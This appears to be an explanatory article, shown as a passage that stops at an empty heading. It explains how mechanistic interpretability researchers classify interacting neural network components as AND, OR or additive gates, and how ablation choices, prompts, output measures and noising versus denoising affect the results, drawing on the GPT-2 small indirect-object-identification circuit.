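# AND, OR and additive gates: describing and testing how components of a neural network combine their effects

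## What it means to call a group of components an AND, OR or additive gate

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network compute its outputs. Its basic experiment is to disable one part and measure how the output changes. The result is easy to interpret when each part does a separate job, but harder when several parts feed the same later part, because the effect of disabling one then depends on how their effects combine.

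Researchers have names for three ways that components combine their effects. In an AND gate, the later component has its effect only if all the components that feed it are intact. In an OR gate, a single intact component is enough for the full effect. In an additive gate (some papers write ADDER), each component contributes its own share, whatever the others do. The words AND and OR come from digital electronics, where a gate is a small device that turns binary signals into another binary signal. Calling two components of a neural network an AND gate is shorthand for a claim about experiments, since the network contains no such devices and works with continuous numbers.

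### The network as a graph

Nearly all the evidence on gates comes from transformers, the architecture of today's language models, and most of it comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers. Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a set of simple units called neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token that could come next, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

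All these components work on the same vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's embedding (the vector with which it enters the model) and the outputs of all earlier layers. The heads within a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream.

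So a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one term of the sum, although six layers lie between them. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one component to another if the first component's output is part of the second's input. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the two ends of an edge the sender and the receiver. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treated the three inputs of an attention head as separate nodes: the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies from there. This gave them 32,923 edges for GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph made up of the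 components and edges that a researcher considers responsible for a particular behaviour.

The residual stream just adds components' outputs together, so two senders can form an AND or OR gate only through a non-linearity in the receiver, such as a neuron's activation function or the softmax that turns query-key matches into attention weights. If the receiver responds in proportion to its input, its senders are additive.

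### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that removes its information, such as zero, its average output over a set of prompts, or its output on another prompt. The last method is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves every component's output, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's output replaced by its saved Louvre output. If the model's answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The experiment can detect only information that differs between the two prompts. A component that encodes only that the sentence is in English, or that a place name should come next, has much the same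 output on both, so replacing its output changes little.

The clean run uses a prompt that elicits the behaviour under study, and the corrupted run uses a changed prompt that does not. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. The two methods can give different results. When components are patched one at a time, noising identifies every input of an AND gate, while denoising identifies every input of an OR gate.

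### The task behind most of the examples

Much of the research on gates is based on a single behaviour of GPT-2 small, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model mainly by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts. For ablations they replaced activations with averages over prompts that used the same templates but three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no right answer.

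A person could solve the task by listing the names, striking out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does something close to this with 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven roles. In the example sentence the roles are these:

- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, "went".
- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first one and write its position into the stream, which signals that the name has occurred before.
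- Induction heads also act at the second "John" and deliver the same signal by another route. They attend to "went", where the previous token heads have left their information.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last token, "to". They pick up the signal from the second "John" and write it into the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John". There are four of them.
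- Name mover heads, also at "to", attend to the earlier names and copy whatever they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, this is mostly "Mary". There are three: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 stands for head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.
- Negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes.
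- Backup name mover heads contribute little in normal operation and take over much of the copying when researchers knock out the name movers. Wang and colleagues list eight.

The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in all their main experiments. In a side test, the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, so the 26 heads depend on MLPs that the circuit does not include.

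Duplicate token heads and induction heads supply the same kind of signal to the S-inhibition heads, so they might form an OR gate. They might equally be additive, with each supplying part of a signal that works better when it is stronger. Describing what each head does is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the definitions of the gates refer to what happens when senders are missing.

### The three gates defined

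Chen and colleagues define each gate by a receiver B and its senders A1, A2 and so on. In an AND gate B = A1 ∧ A2 ∧ …, in an OR gate B = A1 ∨ A2 ∨ …, and in an additive gate B = A1 + A2 + …. AND and OR gates need at least two senders, but an additive gate may have only one, so an edge with no partner counts as additive. The table gives the receiver's effect on the output in each of the four possible states of two senders, on a scale where 1 is the full effect of an AND or OR gate and a1 and a2 are the senders' shares in an additive gate.

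| A1 | A2 | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ablated | ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| intact | ablated | 0 | 1 | a1 |
| ablated | intact | 0 | 1 | a2 |
| intact | intact | 1 | 1 | a1 + a2 |

If a1 and a2 add up to 1, the top and bottom rows are the same for all three gates. The gates differ only in the two middle rows, where one sender works and the other does not. So if removing two heads together has a large effect, we can't tell from that alone which gate they form.

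A single neuron can produce each column. The neuron adds up its inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The simplest is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose each sender outputs 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. The sum of their outputs, x = A1 + A2, is then 0, 1 or 2.

| Unit | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
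| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | OR |
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | additive |

The ReLU has one bend, and the type of gate depends on where the bend falls and which side of it is flat. In the AND unit, the output is flat up to x = 1, so one sender only brings the sum to the threshold and a second is needed to exceed it. In the OR unit, the output rises until x = 1 and is flat after that, so a second sender adds nothing. In the additive unit, the bend is at zero and the output is a straight line over the whole working range.

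Chen and colleagues built these units into a toy transformer with one layer, two heads and a residual stream one number wide. Each head outputs a constant, and ablation sets it to zero. For the additive case, they raised the second head's constant to 1.5 so that the heads contribute different amounts. The output is 1 with only the first head intact, 1.5 with only the second and 2.5 with both. Toy models like this show that ordinary transformer parts can produce all three patterns, but not how often trained models do.

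### "On" and "off" are clean and ablated values

In the toy model, "off" means zero. In a trained model, a component is "on" when it has its clean activation and "off" when it has whatever value the researcher has put in its place, and the gate's label can change with that value. Suppose the senders to the AND unit, ReLU(x − 1), output 1 when intact and 0.5 instead of 0 when ablated. Their sum is then 1 with both ablated, 1.5 with one intact and 2 with both intact. The outputs are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the same unit with the same weights is now an additive gate. Under the same ablation, the OR unit outputs 1 in all four states, and an experimenter would conclude that its senders do not matter.

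The gate label also depends on the prompts, since the clean activations come from them. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that activation patching results apply only to the distribution of prompts used. Two heads that form an OR gate on IOI sentences may do unrelated things on other prompts.

A gate label is also an approximation, because real responses are graded. On IOI prompts, the name mover heads give "Mary" an average attention of 0.59, and no natural line separates attending from not attending. Chen and colleagues note in a footnote that an AND gate with one sender left may still have a slight effect, and an OR gate with one sender gone may lose a little, as long as these amounts are negligible. For the sake of analysis, they also assume that the receiver connects directly to the output, because gates in between would blur the effect. They write that any circuit can be represented as a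 combination of the three gates. That seems too strong to me for measured circuits, since four measured numbers may not match any column of the table.

Calling two heads an AND gate means that, on these prompts and with this ablation and measure of the output, removing either head eliminates nearly all of the receiver's effect. The label does not imply that the heads carry truth values or that the model computes a conjunction. For example, Wang and colleagues varied the position and identity of a name separately and showed that the S-inhibition heads pass on both, with identity having less effect.

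### Faithfulness and completeness

Gates matter for judging circuits as well as for describing them. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. To measure it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare outputs. Wang and colleagues use the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's. For their IOI circuit, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Chen and colleagues compare the whole output distributions of the model and the circuit using KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another), and also report task accuracy.

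A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits, C1 and C2, that run in parallel and feed an OR. C1 alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but an explanation that mentions only C1 omits half of the mechanism. Completeness requires the circuit to include everything that matters. In their version, the circuit C and the model M must still behave similarly when the same components are removed from both, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit, where the backslash means "without". Choosing K = C1 exposes the omission, because it leaves the circuit empty while the model can still use C2.

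A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test each one. Wang and colleagues sampled some at random, tried whole classes of heads, and ran a greedy search for the worst case. Random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps, but the greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their strictest test. Leaving out the backup heads appears to make it less complete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an incompleteness score of 0.474 for a primary circuit in GPT-2 small and 0.300 for the documented circuit, which includes the backups.

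Later work commonly uses a test that takes less computation, which removes the circuit from the model and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. Chen and colleagues adopt it because too small a sample of subsets gives an unreliable score. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called "kill", which equals 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as patching all the candidate components. The removal test corresponds to the single choice K = C, and it can miss a sender in an AND gate. If a circuit contains only one of the gate's two senders, removing that sender is enough to turn off the receiver, so the circuit passes. The faithfulness score does reveal the missing sender. For an OR gate, one sender is enough for faithfulness, but the removal test detects that the other is missing.

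### Where the idea comes from

The parallel sub-circuits of Wang and colleagues were a thought experiment about evaluation, though their backup heads were a counterpart in a real model. In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer around the unit 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which computes OR. They describe it as similar to an AND construction that Gurnee and colleagues published earlier in 2023. The three circuit-discovery methods that Conmy and colleagues tested on this transformer did not recover both inputs. They wrote that many easy fixes exist and that explaining language models "in the wild" should come first.

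In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda used a hypothetical circuit of three components, where C = A AND B or C = A OR B, to explain why noising and denoising give different answers. They suggested that in real transformers, AND structures occur as components in series, such as a head and a later head that depends on it, and OR structures occur as components in parallel, such as a head and its backup. This usage is looser than a definition by senders and receivers. Two heads in a chain behave like an AND under ablation, because ablating either one breaks the chain, but they need not send to the same receiver.

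In 2025, Chen and colleagues added the additive gate to complete the three-gate scheme, and proposed sorting all the edges of a circuit into the three types by comparing the results of noising and denoising. They tested the scheme on GPT-2 small, with IOI and two other tasks. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), on what post-training does to circuits, restates the scheme in terms of components that switch between states 1 and 0. *CLUE* (2025) applies it to unlearning, the attempt to make a model lose some of its knowledge and keep the rest. It relabels additive gates as OR gates in the circuit to forget and as AND gates in the circuit to retain, so all of their senders must be removed in the first circuit and kept in the second. This is a cautious rule for editing a model, but it no longer describes how those senders combine.

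Vaidyanathan and colleagues count the work of Chen and colleagues among methods that keep the search manageable by fixing the structure of the interactions in advance. The method of Vaidyanathan and colleagues scores sets of components without assigning them to gates. They ran it on models of up to 8 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2 small.

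## Choosing the ablation value, the prompts and the output measure

Before testing two components for a gate, a researcher has to choose the values that will replace their outputs when they are ablated, the prompts to run and the output measure. Any of these choices can change which gate the test appears to find. The test measures the interaction, Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00, where Y is the output measure and each 1 or 0 marks a component as intact or ablated. If the full effect, Y11 − Y00, is 1, the interaction is 1 for an AND gate, −1 for an OR gate and 0 for an additive gate. The prompts and the output measure affect all four terms, and the ablation values affect every term except Y11.

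### What to put in a component's place

Zero is the simplest replacement. It needs no second prompt and removes everything the component writes, including information that is the same on every prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, suggest it for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name. But zero has no special meaning inside the model, so if a component's normal output is far from zero, replacing it with zero can put later components into states that never occurred in training.

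Mean ablation keeps the part of a component's output that is constant across a set of prompts and removes the part that varies, but the average may be a value that the component never produces. If a sender outputs 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.5, the replacement that makes the AND unit ReLU(x − 1) look additive. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats earlier objections that mean ablation can take a model outside its normal range, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation the model relies on. The paper still uses mean ablation, partly because it gives much more complete circuits than activation patching.

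Researchers who use Gaussian noise usually add it to the embeddings of the key tokens and let the effects spread through the model. This way they don't need to find a matched prompt, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the result depends heavily on the noise level. If the noise is slightly too weak, the model still gives the right answer.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the second "John" in IOI prompts either with noise or by swapping in another name, then denoised one head at a time. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the measure, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three name movers using the name swap, but only two S-inhibition heads and no name movers using noise.

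Noise seems to disrupt the model's internal mechanisms as well as remove information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. The swap preserved this pattern with the names exchanged, but under noise the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the other. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, the logit difference returned to 1.04 after the swap but only to 0.49 after noise, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. From the noise experiment alone, a researcher might conclude that the S-inhibition heads need to act together with another component, as in an AND gate.

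Both papers therefore recommend using activations from a corrupted prompt where possible, because the model actually produces such values and the researcher controls what differs between the prompts. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out the drawbacks. Researchers have to design matching prompts for each task, and some behaviours have no obvious match. The corrupted prompt also shares most of its words with the clean one, so the replacement activations may still carry useful information.

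Li and Janson argue that replacing a component's activation does harm both by deleting information and by inserting false information that can "spoof" later components. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the originals on average. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as an activation from a random prompt. No constant carries information about the current prompt, so they attribute the extra damage from the other replacements to spoofing.

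Spoofing can also produce an interaction. If two replacement values come from the same corrupted prompt, they are consistent with each other. If only one component is ablated, its replacement conflicts with the other component's original value. Ablating both may therefore disrupt the model little more than ablating one. Each single ablation then has a large effect and the joint ablation adds little, which is the pattern of an AND gate.

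### What the corrupted prompt changes

Patching detects only what differs between two prompts, so the choice of corruption determines which senders a gate can appear to have. The table adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the clean sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Change | Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
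| Swap the repeated name | Mary and John … Mary | John, named second | the answer's identity and position |
| Swap all the names | John and Mary … Mary | John, named first | the answer's identity, with its position fixed |
| Replace the answer's name | Alice and John … John | Alice, named first | where the model represents the name |
| Remove the repetition | Mary and John … Alice | none | whether a name occurs twice |
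| Replace all the names | Alice and Bob … Charlie | none | all components that handle the names |

Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second "John". After corrupting the two earlier names instead, they found all three name movers with nearly every combination of corruption method and output measure.

The choice of corruption can also hide one of a gate's inputs. To copy "Mary", a name mover needs both the S-inhibition signal and the right name at the position it attends to, so the two inputs should behave like an AND gate. But if the corruption changes only the last name, the earlier names are the same in both runs, so patching them has no effect and the S-inhibition signal appears to act alone. Replacing all the names lets both inputs vary.

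Even a corruption that changes much of the prompt cannot reveal the role of an activation that is the same on every prompt. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because researchers compiled it from a hand-written program. It computes what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". One edge into its attention head supplies only the positions of the tokens, which do not depend on the text. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which removes the positions, but not under ablation with activations from another prompt, which carry the same positions. Conmy and colleagues had tested three discovery methods that use corrupted prompts, but had scored them against the circuit defined by zero ablation, and none scored perfectly. All three do when the circuit is also defined using corrupted prompts.

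Heimersheim and Nanda advise making narrow changes to the prompt when exploring, to learn what each component responds to, and broad changes when confirming a circuit, so that everything in the hypothesis varies. Narrow changes have a drawback in gate tests, because the more alike the prompts are, the smaller any interaction between components can be.

### Which number to read off

Suppose two components each add 2 to the logit difference, whatever the other does, so they are additive on that scale. If the model assigns probability to only two names, the probability of the correct one is the logistic function of the logit difference d, 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The table gives this probability for three baselines, where the baseline is the logit difference with both components ablated.

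| Baseline | Neither intact | One intact | Both intact | Sum of single gains | Joint gain | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.202 | 0.482 | AND |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.762 | additive |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.762 | 0.482 | OR |

The components do the same thing in every row. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and shallow at both ends, so the apparent gate depends on where the baseline falls. IOI prompts tend to start near the top. At the average clean logit difference of 3.56, the right name has a probability of 0.972 in this two-name model. Removing either component alone lowers that probability by 0.146. Removing both lowers it by 0.581, which looks like an OR gate because it is about twice the sum of the single losses.

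The results also change with the output measure. The next table keeps the baseline at −4 and varies only the measure. KL divergence compares each output with the output when both components are intact, so a decrease in divergence counts as a gain.

| Measure | Neither intact | One intact | Both intact | Sum of single gains | Joint gain | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | additive |
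| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.202 | 0.482 | AND |
| Log-probability | −4.018 | −2.127 | −0.693 | 3.782 | 3.325 | weak OR |
| KL divergence | 1.325 | 0.434 | 0 | 1.782 | 1.325 | OR |

Accuracy is the most extreme case, because it depends only on whether d is above zero. When the baseline is −3, the answer is still wrong with one component and becomes right with two, so accuracy shows a perfect AND gate. It shows a perfect OR gate when the baseline is −1, because one component is then enough to make the answer right.

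So "additive" has a definite meaning only once the researcher states the scale. Exact AND and OR gates depend less on that choice. For example, if removing either component reduces the logit difference to its minimum, it also minimizes the probability and any other measure that always rises with the logit difference. The classification is less certain when the effects are graded, as they often are in trained models.

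The usual output measure is logit difference, because the logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream, where the components' outputs add up. A head that always writes the same amount in favour of "Mary" therefore adds about the same logit difference whatever the other heads do. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a rise of 2 in one logit can raise its probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the baseline. Logit difference also cancels out the effect of any component that raises both names' logits equally, such as one that only predicts that some name comes next.

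Another weakness of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's swap experiment, the original correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the threshold for detection. The same head's effect on the logit difference was easily large enough to be detected.

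Logit difference also fails in some cases. It rises when the right name's logit goes up or when the wrong name's goes down. In a corrupted run the wrong name has a much higher logit, so a patch that damages the model can bring the two logits closer together and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each logit separately. The linearity is also only approximate, because the model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, and some components adjust their output to what earlier ones have written. If the behaviour under study is predicting that a name comes next, the cancellation that helps on IOI removes the effect of interest.

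Log-probability doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, but it levels off once the model favours the right answer. KL divergence counts changes in either direction, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) also reports numerical problems with KL divergence. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run, and giving logit difference the most weight when the measures disagree.

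### How much findings change in practice

Most of the evidence here concerns circuits and their scores, so it bears on gate labels only indirectly. For example, the IOI circuit has a reported faithfulness of 87%, but Miller and colleagues found that the score depends on the ablation method. They ablated components or edges, at selected or all token positions, using mean or corrupted activations. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

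Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuit itself changes. They found circuits with gradient-based methods, which estimate the effect of patching every edge without running each patch, and measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, switching from mean ablation to patching with corrupted activations, with other settings fixed, gave an overlap of 0.960 for subject–verb agreement but only 0.571 for naming a later year than the one in the prompt. The year circuits had 28 edges under mean ablation and 16 under patching, so an overlap of 0.571 implies that all 16 were among the 28. The two circuits' predictions differed from the full model's about equally often, so faithfulness gives little reason to prefer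 either, but any gate that included one of the 12 missing edges would lose a sender. In GPT-2 small, they also found that the circuit changed with the amplitude of Gaussian noise, so the strength of an ablation matters as well as its kind.

The circuit found depended on the sample of prompts, even when the task stayed the same. Across three models and three tasks, circuits from randomly redrawn samples of the same dataset had an average overlap of 0.561. The average was 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, which were tested on two of the tasks. The researchers tentatively propose redrawing the sample at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8.

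When Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each prompt separately, they found much larger differences than the paraphrase figure indicates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a milder split on IOI in larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Llama model, prompts that differed only in the order of the names shared a cluster of circuits, while passive sentences mostly formed a separate one.

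Averaging over such templates can make two components appear to form a gate that isn't present on any individual prompt. Suppose half of the prompts depend only on component A1 and the other half only on A2. The average effect is 1 with both components intact, 0.5 with either one and 0 with neither. This is exactly additive, although the two components never work together on the same prompt. Computing the effects separately for each template would show that only one component matters in each.

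Different circuits can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, but in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of their performance. Low overlap between circuits may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice among interchangeable edges. They also found that keeping all outgoing edges of the selected components, rather than only the selected edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Because a gate label refers to particular edges, the relevant test is the one that keeps only the selected edges.

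Some findings hardly depend on the ablation value. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation about how consistent circuits are across prompts and how specific they are to a task. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), examples in the prompt teach a model to give sums that are one too high. Ablating the relevant heads with zeros, means or values matched to each prompt always reduced accuracy on the altered sums to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. However, accuracy is a coarse measure and could hide differences in degree.

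Whether other heads are already ablated can matter more than the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scores rankings of heads by how well they pick out the backup heads in GPT-2 small on IOI, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by their individual ablation effects scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with activations from random prompts, 0.699 with Gaussian values and 0.753 with means. Ranking them by their effects once other heads were already ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacement values.

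## Patching one component at a time, in both directions

The least compute-intensive test for a gate patches one component at a time, first by noising (patching its activation from the corrupted run into the clean run) and then by denoising (the reverse). For each component, the test compares four outputs, two from the unpatched runs and two from the patched ones. All components share the unpatched runs, so testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 290 runs per pair of prompts. Ablating every pair of heads would take 10,296 runs.

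### What each direction finds at each gate

In a gate where senders A1 and A2 feed receiver B, noising starts with both senders intact and disables one, while denoising starts with both ablated and restores one. Both procedures leave only one sender working, which is the state in which the three gates behave differently.

At an AND gate, noising either A1 or A2 leaves only the other working, so B's effect falls from 1 to 0. Denoising A1 leaves A2 corrupted, so B's effect stays at 0. At an OR gate, noising A1 changes nothing because A2 is still enough, while denoising A1 raises B's effect from 0 to 1. At an additive gate, noising A1 removes its share a1, and denoising A1 restores it.

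| Gate | B's effect when A1 is noised | B's effect when A1 is denoised | Senders found by noising | Senders found by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | both | neither |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | neither | both |
| Additive | a1 + a2 → a2 | 0 → a1 | both | both |

The AND and OR rows come from Heimersheim and Nanda, and the additive row comes from Chen and colleagues. (In the paragraph on OR gates, Heimersheim and Nanda twice write "denoising" where they mean "noising".) Patching detects the receiver, B, in both directions at every gate, because corrupting B's output removes the effect and restoring that output brings the effect back.

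Patching in one direction is therefore not enough to label a gate. A sender found by noising may belong to an AND gate or an additive one, and a sender found by denoising may belong to an OR gate or an additive one. In a trained model, the sizes of the two effects also matter. If noising a head lowers the logit difference by 0.8 and denoising the head raises it by 0.3, the head is found in both directions, but its behaviour lies between additive and AND. Recording only whether each head passes a threshold would hide this.

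Suppose components A and B are in series, with A feeding B, and nothing else that differs between the prompts matters. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, as it would if both were inputs to an AND gate. But denoising either one also restores the behaviour, which denoising a single input to an AND gate would not do. Denoising A is enough because B then computes its output from A's clean output. Patching in both directions can therefore tell a simple chain from an AND gate.

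Patching in both directions can also miss a component that matters. If B = (A1 AND A2) OR A3, noising A1 has no effect because A3 still turns B on, and denoising A1 has no effect because A2 is still off.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the two directions with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer, L0H0, copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer, L1N42, responds to the mix of the two embeddings and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component contributes to this completion. The corrupted prompts are random English words, so both words change.

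| Activation patched alone | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | breaks the completion | no effect |
| Embedding of "Peace" | breaks the completion | no effect |
| Output of L0H0 | breaks the completion | no effect |
| Output of L1N42 | breaks the completion | restores the completion |

The neuron is an AND gate whose senders are L0H0 and the embedding of "Peace". If a researcher denoises only L0H0, the neuron receives "Nobel" with a random second word and doesn't respond. It also doesn't respond if they denoise only the embedding of "Peace", because the first word is still random.

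Denoising the neuron works because its saved activation comes from the clean run, where both inputs were present. The activation already reflects those inputs, so the head and the embeddings no longer have to be correct in the corrupted run. In general, a clean activation patched into layer N includes the effects of the clean components in earlier layers. A researcher who used only denoising would conclude that the neuron works alone, and would miss the head that supplies half of its input.

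When Heimersheim and Nanda call an activation "sufficient", they mean it forms a cross-section of the circuit, which is a set of activations that together cover every route from the changed words to the output. The neuron is a cross-section by itself. L0H0 and the embedding of "Peace" form another, as do the two embeddings. The embedding of "Nobel" and the output of L0H0 do not, because both lie on the same route and neither brings back "Peace". A cross-section may contain only a small part of the circuit. A component that noising finds does belong to the circuit, but one noising result doesn't show what else the circuit contains.

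The difference between denoising and noising is easier to count with path patching, in which a patch reaches only one chosen receiver. A researcher can restore the completion by denoising just two paths, from "Nobel" to L0H0 and from "Peace" to L1N42, because the restored head then passes its output on to the neuron. To keep the completion while noising everything else, the researcher has to leave three paths clean, those two and the path from L0H0 to L1N42. Noising therefore requires identifying the whole circuit, since any path not kept clean is corrupted.

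As with the IOI prompts, changing less of the prompt can hide one of the gate's inputs. If the corrupted prompt is "X Peace", where X is a random word, denoising L0H0 restores the completion by itself and noising the embedding of "Peace" has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that denoising tends to have low sensitivity and noising high sensitivity, and that using similar prompts makes denoising more sensitive and noising less so. The toy circuit suggests this is because restoring one component is more likely to restore everything that was missing when the prompts differ little.

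### Noising as denoising plus an interaction

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) names the gap between the two directions and gives a formula for it. (This is a different paper from *Slaying the Hydra*, which has the same first author.) It starts from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that bypasses it. Here the treatment is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and the mediator is the patched component. Every component in a transformer can be bypassed, because the residual stream carries the outputs of other components past it.

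Let the first digit of Y stand for the component and the second for the rest of the model, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then Y11 is the output of the clean run and Y00 that of the corrupted run. Noising the component gives Y01, and denoising it gives Y10. The effects are

- natural indirect effect, measured by noising: NIE = Y11 − Y01
- pure indirect effect, measured by denoising: PIE = Y10 − Y00
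- interaction: INT = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the third, so NIE = PIE + INT. Noising measures the component's contribution when everything else is clean, and denoising measures it when everything else is corrupted. The difference, INT, has the same form as the interaction between two components, with the rest of the model in place of the second. Authors, including Pearl in his original naming, use these terms in different ways, so it is safer to compare formulas than names.

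The rest of the model also has its own effect, called the pure direct effect, PDE = Y01 − Y00. The total effect of the prompt change is then PIE + PDE + INT. For a two-sender gate, the rest of the model is the other sender.

| Gate | PIE of A1 | NIE of A1 | PDE | INT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Additive | a1 | a1 | a2 | 0 | a1 + a2 |

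At the AND gate, neither sender has an effect alone, so the whole effect comes from their interaction. At the OR gate, each sender alone produces the full effect of 1, so their separate effects add up to 2 and the interaction is −1.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out that noising is the usual way to measure a component's importance, and that researchers tend to interpret the result as the component's own contribution, although it includes INT. Including the interaction is useful for predicting what will break if a head is removed from the working model, but not for finding out what the head does by itself. These authors advise against trying to remove INT and propose reporting it as a separate measurement.

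### When the two directions agree

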